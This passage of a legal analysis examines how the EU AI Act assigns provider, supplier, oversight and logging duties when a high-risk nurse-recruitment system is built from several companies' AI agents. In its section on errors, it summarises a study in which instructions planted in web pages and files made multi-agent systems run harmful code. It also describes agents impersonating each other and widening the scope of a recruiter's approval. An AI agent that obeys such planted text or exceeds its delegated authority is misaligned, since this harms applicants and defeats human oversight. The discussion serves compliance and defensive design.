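Paragraph 75 settles the classification but not who must carry out the assessment. By definition, the provider specifies the intended purpose, so a "combined intended purpose" presupposes that the combination has a provider. Who that provider is depends on how the agents were combined.

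| Arrangement | Provider of the whole | Evidence needed from others | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells all five agents, built on its own model | A | Little | AI Office |
| B combines its own agents with those of E and F | B | On three agents and two models | National authority |
| The hospital buys five agents and connects them | Probably the hospital | On five agents and their models | National authority |

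A has the easiest task because it can inspect every agent and the model, but all five agents may share that model's mistakes. If A buys in F's messaging agent, it is less clear who supervises the system. The AI Office's competence depends on who developed the model, but Article 75(1) does not address a system that runs on two models from different developers.

In the second arrangement, B is the provider because it sells the combination under its own name. E and F can agree to compensate B for faulty agents, but an authority will still hold B responsible for the assessment.

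The third arrangement is the least certain. A hospital that connects agents for its own use arguably develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which would make it the provider. It would then have to assess the combined system before using it to shortlist nurses.

The hospital might avoid this if B had planned for it. Suppose B sells only the scoring agent, and its instructions allow customers to connect any reading agent that returns data in a set format and passes a set accuracy test. A hospital that stays within those limits is arguably still a deployer following instructions, but B must have evidence covering the full range of reading agents it allows. If the hospital connects an agent outside those limits, that may count as a substantial modification of B's agent and make the hospital a provider under Article 25(1).

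In his paper on evolving AI systems, Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the makers of the parts and the operator that connects them when only the combination of several systems is high-risk. The hospital is the best legal fit for this responsibility, since only the hospital chose the combination and can test it. But it is also the least equipped, and would do better to pay an integrator like B to take on the role.

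### What the suppliers owe

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended text of Article 25(4), which requires B to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies it with a system, model, tool, service, component or process. The agreement must set out the information, access and help that the supplier will provide, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty binds both sides, so B also breaches it if B never asks E for an agreement.

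During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend these value chain duties to providers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches. The final text of the Act does both. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for such contracts, although the clause on those terms still mentions only tools, services, components and processes.

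B's agreement with E should cover how often the reading agent misreads CVs from different countries, what tends to cause mistakes, and how E tested for them. It should also give B a test version, access to logs and notice of changes. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier must send unasked, such as news of an update, from information it provides on request, such as answers after an incident. B needs both kinds, because it cannot ask about a change it does not know about.

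Schnurr would let the provider ask suppliers only for what it needs to meet a particular duty, with more questions allowed about parts that have more influence on the system's risks. B could therefore ask more about the reading agent, which determines what the scoring agent sees, than about a program that only sends approved emails. For very sensitive material, such as security flaws, he suggests that suppliers disclose it to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the provider. He concedes that Article 25(4) gives no stand-alone legal basis for either.

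**Suppliers further up the chain.** F's messaging agent runs on a model whose developer has no contract with B and may never have heard of B. Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies a model "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, which on its face includes this developer. Schnurr wants this duty to apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. F would then collect from its own supplier what B needs. He finds some support in Recital 88 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which refers to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

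Passing information along the chain is the only practical method when B cannot identify every supplier. But the article does not limit the duty to direct contracts, and lawmakers expressly added models to it in 2026. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely leaves open what F's supplier owes F. If F negotiated a weak contract, B could lack the evidence and have nobody to demand it from. Large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading, and Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

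Article 25(4) exempts third parties that publicly release tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. If E's reading agent uses an open-source program to convert scanned pages into text, the program's developers have no obligations to B under Article 25(4). The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

Article 53 may exempt developers of open models from preparing information for companies that build on their models, but Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. It is hard to see how a developer could sign one with every company that downloads its weights. The status of a complete open-source agent is also uncertain, because Article 25(4) mentions "AI system" in the obligation but not in its open-source exemption. The exemption could still cover the agent as a component, and B can inspect its code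 either way.

### Errors that add up and errors that coincide

Suppose each of the five agents handles 98% of applications correctly and their errors are independent. All five handle an application correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), so about 96 of every 1,000 applicants experience at least one error. For the whole chain to reach 98%, each agent would need to be right about 99.6% of the time.

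This is only a rough guide, because some errors are harmless and the checking agent may catch others. But an early error can also make a later agent's result wrong even if that agent makes no mistake. If the reading agent misses a certificate, the scoring agent can follow every rule and still give the applicant too few points.

The weakest assumption is that the scoring and checking agents make errors independently, because both run on A's model. Suppose the scoring agent gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and E's tests show that the checking agent misses 10% of randomly planted errors. B would expect five wrong scores to get through. If the checking agent misses half of the errors the scoring agent actually makes, 25 get through. Both agents might fail to recognise "UCI" in an application like Inês Costa's, and the checking agent would then confirm the scoring agent's mistake.

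Buying a checking agent that runs on a different model may help less than B hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across developers. B should therefore add a different kind of check, such as ordinary software that compares the extracted years of experience with the dates in the CV.

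For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They read 150 of them closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Some agents withheld information that others needed, or ignored what another agent had told them. E could test its reading agent thoroughly on its own without seeing either failure.

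*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of combining them, in 180 configurations across four benchmarks. Compared with a single agent, errors grew about 17-fold when several agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. Central coordination improved results by about 80% on a task that agents could divide into parallel parts. On a task in which each step depended on the last, every combination did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Recruitment involves both kinds of work, because agents can read 500 applications in parallel, but each application must be read, scored and checked in order.

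Combining agents also creates new openings for attack. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov planted instructions in web pages and files that multi-agent systems would read. With agents running on GPT-4o, web-based attacks made the systems run harmful code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the coordinating software. Some attacks succeeded even when the individual agents resisted such instructions on their own. B's coordinating agent could treat text from a CV as a trustworthy report because it comes from the reading agent.

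All these experiments used models that are now old, and few of the tasks resembled recruitment. The rates are therefore a poor forecast for B's system, but the kinds of failure are worth testing for.

### What the file must add

Annex IV already requires B to explain how the system's software components feed into each other. For five agents from three companies, this means listing each agent's maker, version, model and permissions, and every route information takes between them. The list should also show what the agents share, because a fault in A's model or servers could cause four of them to fail or make errors at once.

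B cannot simply add up its suppliers' test results. Suppose that with perfect data, the scoring agent shortlists 30% of locally trained nurses and 28.5% of equally qualified nurses who trained abroad. The reading agent then loses relevant experience from 7% of the foreign CVs, and none of those applicants makes the shortlist. Finally, the messaging agent fails to deliver 5% of invitations to foreign phone numbers. If local applicants have neither problem, the gap grows like this:

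| Stage | Trained locally | Trained abroad | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with perfect data | 30.0% | 28.5% | 1.5 |
| After reading errors | 30.0% | 26.5% | 3.5 |
| After undelivered invitations | 30.0% | 25.2% | 4.8 |

Each agent adds at most two points, but the total exceeds the four-point limit B set for its earlier agent. B would find this only by following paired applications from CV to invitation.

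The file also needs tests of what happens when one agent fails. B could make each agent stop responding, answer late, return another applicant's data, or pass on planted instructions. Running each of these four faults 50 times in each of the five agents would take 1,000 runs. The system should detect the fault and hold the application for a recruiter, rather than let the coordinating agent guess the missing information.

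B should run the handover tests itself even if E and F supply good evidence on their own agents. For example, E may record a licence as "pending" while B's scoring agent accepts only "valid" or "not valid", and neither company would find the problem by testing its own agent alone. The file should also include the supplier agreements and any requests a supplier refused, because a refusal may explain why B tested one area more heavily.

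### Whether approval survives delegation

The hospital's recruiters need one place where they can see and stop all five agents. A stop button that halts only the coordinating agent is not enough, because F's messaging agent may still have 35 rejections queued on F's servers. If each agent stops when told to 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five stop only about 95% of the time.

B can reduce this risk by controlling access centrally. Each agent would need a short-lived permission from B's software for every task, and pressing stop would cancel all these permissions at once. The agents should also halt if they lose contact with that software, so a crash does not leave the messaging agent working alone. B's contracts with E and F need to require these controls, and B should test them on E's and F's servers as well as its own.

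Human approval is harder to preserve across several agents than the ability to stop the system. Suppose a recruiter approves the rejection of 40 applicants who have no nursing licence. The coordinating agent passes this on as "reject everyone without a confirmed licence". Three more people have since applied, and the register has not yet confirmed their licences, so the messaging agent rejects 43 people although the recruiter reviewed only 40.

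To prevent this, B should tie each approval to a particular applicant, message and version of the score. The software that sends the email, rather than the coordinating agent, should check that the approval exists and still applies. If the score changes after the recruiter approves it, the approval should lapse. An agent that hands over a task should also be unable to grant more authority than it has. Otherwise, the reading agent, which cannot send email, could have one sent by asking the messaging agent.

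Article 14 requires oversight that is effective and suits the system's level of autonomy. Although it does not mention delegation between agents, a recruiter's approval is not effective oversight if another agent can later widen its scope.

### One trace across three companies

Inês Costa's rejection shows why separate logs are not enough. Suppose the five agents had handled her application, and B had recorded each handover under the same case number:

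| Handover | What the sender passed on | Authority for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating (B) to reading (E) | One CV and two certificates | Read application 0417 only |
| Reading (E) to coordinating (B) | One year in intensive care; four years in a "UCI", not classified | Choose the next step |
| Coordinating (B) to scoring (B) | One year in intensive care | Score application 0417 |
| Scoring (B) to checking (E) | 50 of 100 points, with the data used | Review the score |
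| Checking (E) to coordinating (B) | Score matches the data | Prepare a draft for the recruiter |
| Coordinating (B) to messaging (F) | Rejection approved by recruiter R-14 | Send one message to one address |

Each agent's log looks sound on its own. The reading agent flagged "UCI" as uncertain, the scoring agent gave the right points for one year, and the checking agent found no mistake in the data it received. Only the handovers show that the coordinating agent dropped the four unclassified years.

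The trace must also show who sent each message. If agents identify themselves only by name, an attacker could pose as the checking agent and confirm a false score. B can have each agent sign its messages with its own cryptographic key and record the agent's version and permissions at the time. The companies' clocks must also agree, or nobody can tell whether an approval came before or after an email.

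B may not control all these records. Schnurr points out that providers typically cannot access the logs of suppliers whose services they use through an API. F is not the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 does not oblige F to keep its logs for six months. B should agree with E and F on case numbers, retention periods and access, and limit the personal data each of them stores.

The same applies to incidents. Schnurr notes that Article 73 does not require suppliers to help investigate an incident, except where Article 25(4) covers such help. B usually has no more than 15 days to report, so an agreement that gives F a month to hand over its logs would allow too much time. E should also have to warn B if the reading agent causes serious errors at another customer.

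### Replacing one agent

Suppose E updates its reading agent to report only experience that a certificate confirms. By E's measure, errors fall from 4% to 2%. But many nurses who trained abroad document their experience with reference letters, so the scoring agent now gives them fewer points. The combined system has become less fair, even though B has changed nothing.

Schnurr describes a similar case in a hospital that uses systems from four vendors for surgical care. One system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of that system. The alarm system may still perform worse, because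 it now receives risk estimates unlike those it was tested on.

Schnurr finds it unclear where the substantial modification lies in such cases, or who should be responsible for it. The whole-system rule answers this fairly well for B's agents. B is the provider of the whole system, so it must judge whether E's update affects that system's compliance, even if E's agent would need no assessment on its own. In the surgical example, however, the four vendors sell separately assessed systems, and only the hospital knows how they fit together. Unless the hospital counts as the provider of the combination, nobody has a clear duty to reassess it.

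As with A's model, B needs access to the old version while it tests the new one. B should also approve versions as a set. If each of the five agents exists in an old and a new version, there are 32 possible combinations, and B will have tested very few of them. A coordinating agent that can pick whichever version is available could easily assemble an untested combination.

### Agents that meet only at run time

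In the examples so far, someone has chosen the agents in advance. Now suppose Costa applies for another post through an agent that firm H sells to job-seekers. The agent finds vacancies, fills in applications, answers employers' questions and books interviews. H's agent and B's system exchange messages for the first time when Costa applies, and the two companies have no contract with each other.

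It is hard to say who assembled this combination. The hospital opened its recruitment system to outside agents, and Costa chose H's product, but neither designed the exchange. The whole-system rule fits poorly, because paragraph 75 refers to components that someone has configured for a high-risk use. If the rule applied to every pair of agents whose messages influence a decision, H could share responsibility for every employer's system that its customers happen to contact.

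There is a good argument that the Act covers the situation anyway. B's system is high-risk regardless of who sends it input. Article 15(4) requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people "or other systems". Annex IV requires B to describe how the system interacts with AI systems that are not part of it, and Article 72 requires monitoring to include such interactions where relevant. On this view, B should treat what H's agent sends much like a CV, as outside input that may be wrong or hostile.

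Suppose B's system invites 100 applicants to book one of 60 interview slots, first come, first served. Forty applicants have agents that reply within a minute and take 40 slots. The other 60 compete for the remaining 20, so only one in three of them gets an interview. Neither B's system nor the applicants' agents have judged anyone unfairly, but applicants without an agent are at a severe disadvantage. B could have found this problem by testing its system with simulated versions of applicants' agents, and could fix it by giving everyone two days to reply before assigning slots.

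The opposing view is that the Act leaves a gap. CERRE (2025) argues that agentic AI does not fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose model category, because it works across changing tasks and contexts and much of its risk depends on how it is deployed. Information is also hard to obtain. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible for connections that arise only at run time, when a supplier may not know that a high-risk system is using its service.

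Part of the gap is on Costa's side of the exchange. H's agent might tell the hospital that she has never worked nights, or decline an interview because it misunderstood her salary wishes. The agent is probably not high-risk, because it represents an applicant rather than selecting among them. H would then have no duty under Article 12 to keep logs, and Costa is not a deployer, because she uses the agent privately. B's log would show what H's agent wrote, but not why the agent wrote it.

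The position is different if B's own coordinating agent finds an unknown translation agent in an online directory at run time and sends it a Polish certificate. B's system has chosen this agent and uses its output to score someone, so the translation is part of the system B must assess. Schnurr would impose no duty under Article 25(4) on the translator's provider unless it had a direct contract with B concerning the system. B would still have to show, without that provider's help, that its system complies. B should therefore limit the coordinating agent to a list of agents B has tested.

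The gap is widest when none of the agents is high-risk. A hospital manager might ask a general office agent to "find cover for the night shift". The agent could contact several nurses' personal agents, compare their answers and offer the work to one of them. Nobody sold any of these agents for recruitment, and the manager never asked for a ranking. Schnurr doubts that Article 25(1)(c) suits a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour, because the provision assumes that someone deliberately changed the use. An authority could argue that the manager's request was such a change, but one vague sentence is weak evidence of a new intended purpose. Agents can also combine without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's test agents did with their improvised message board.

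The Act covers combinations of agents formed at run time reasonably well when at least one is a high-risk system whose provider can test it with outside agents, but poorly when the high-risk use arises only from the agents' interaction. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 could narrow that gap by specifying when a company that lets its agent contact others becomes responsible for what the agents do together.

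### Compensation for a wrongful rejection

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in E's reading agent makes B's whole system defective, B and E can both be liable for the same damage, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either without working out how the companies should share the blame. The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, neither purely economic loss nor discrimination is enough by itself. A nurse who loses a job opportunity because two agents misread her CV will usually have suffered only those kinds of harm, so she would have to rely on equality law, data-protection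 law or national liability rules instead.
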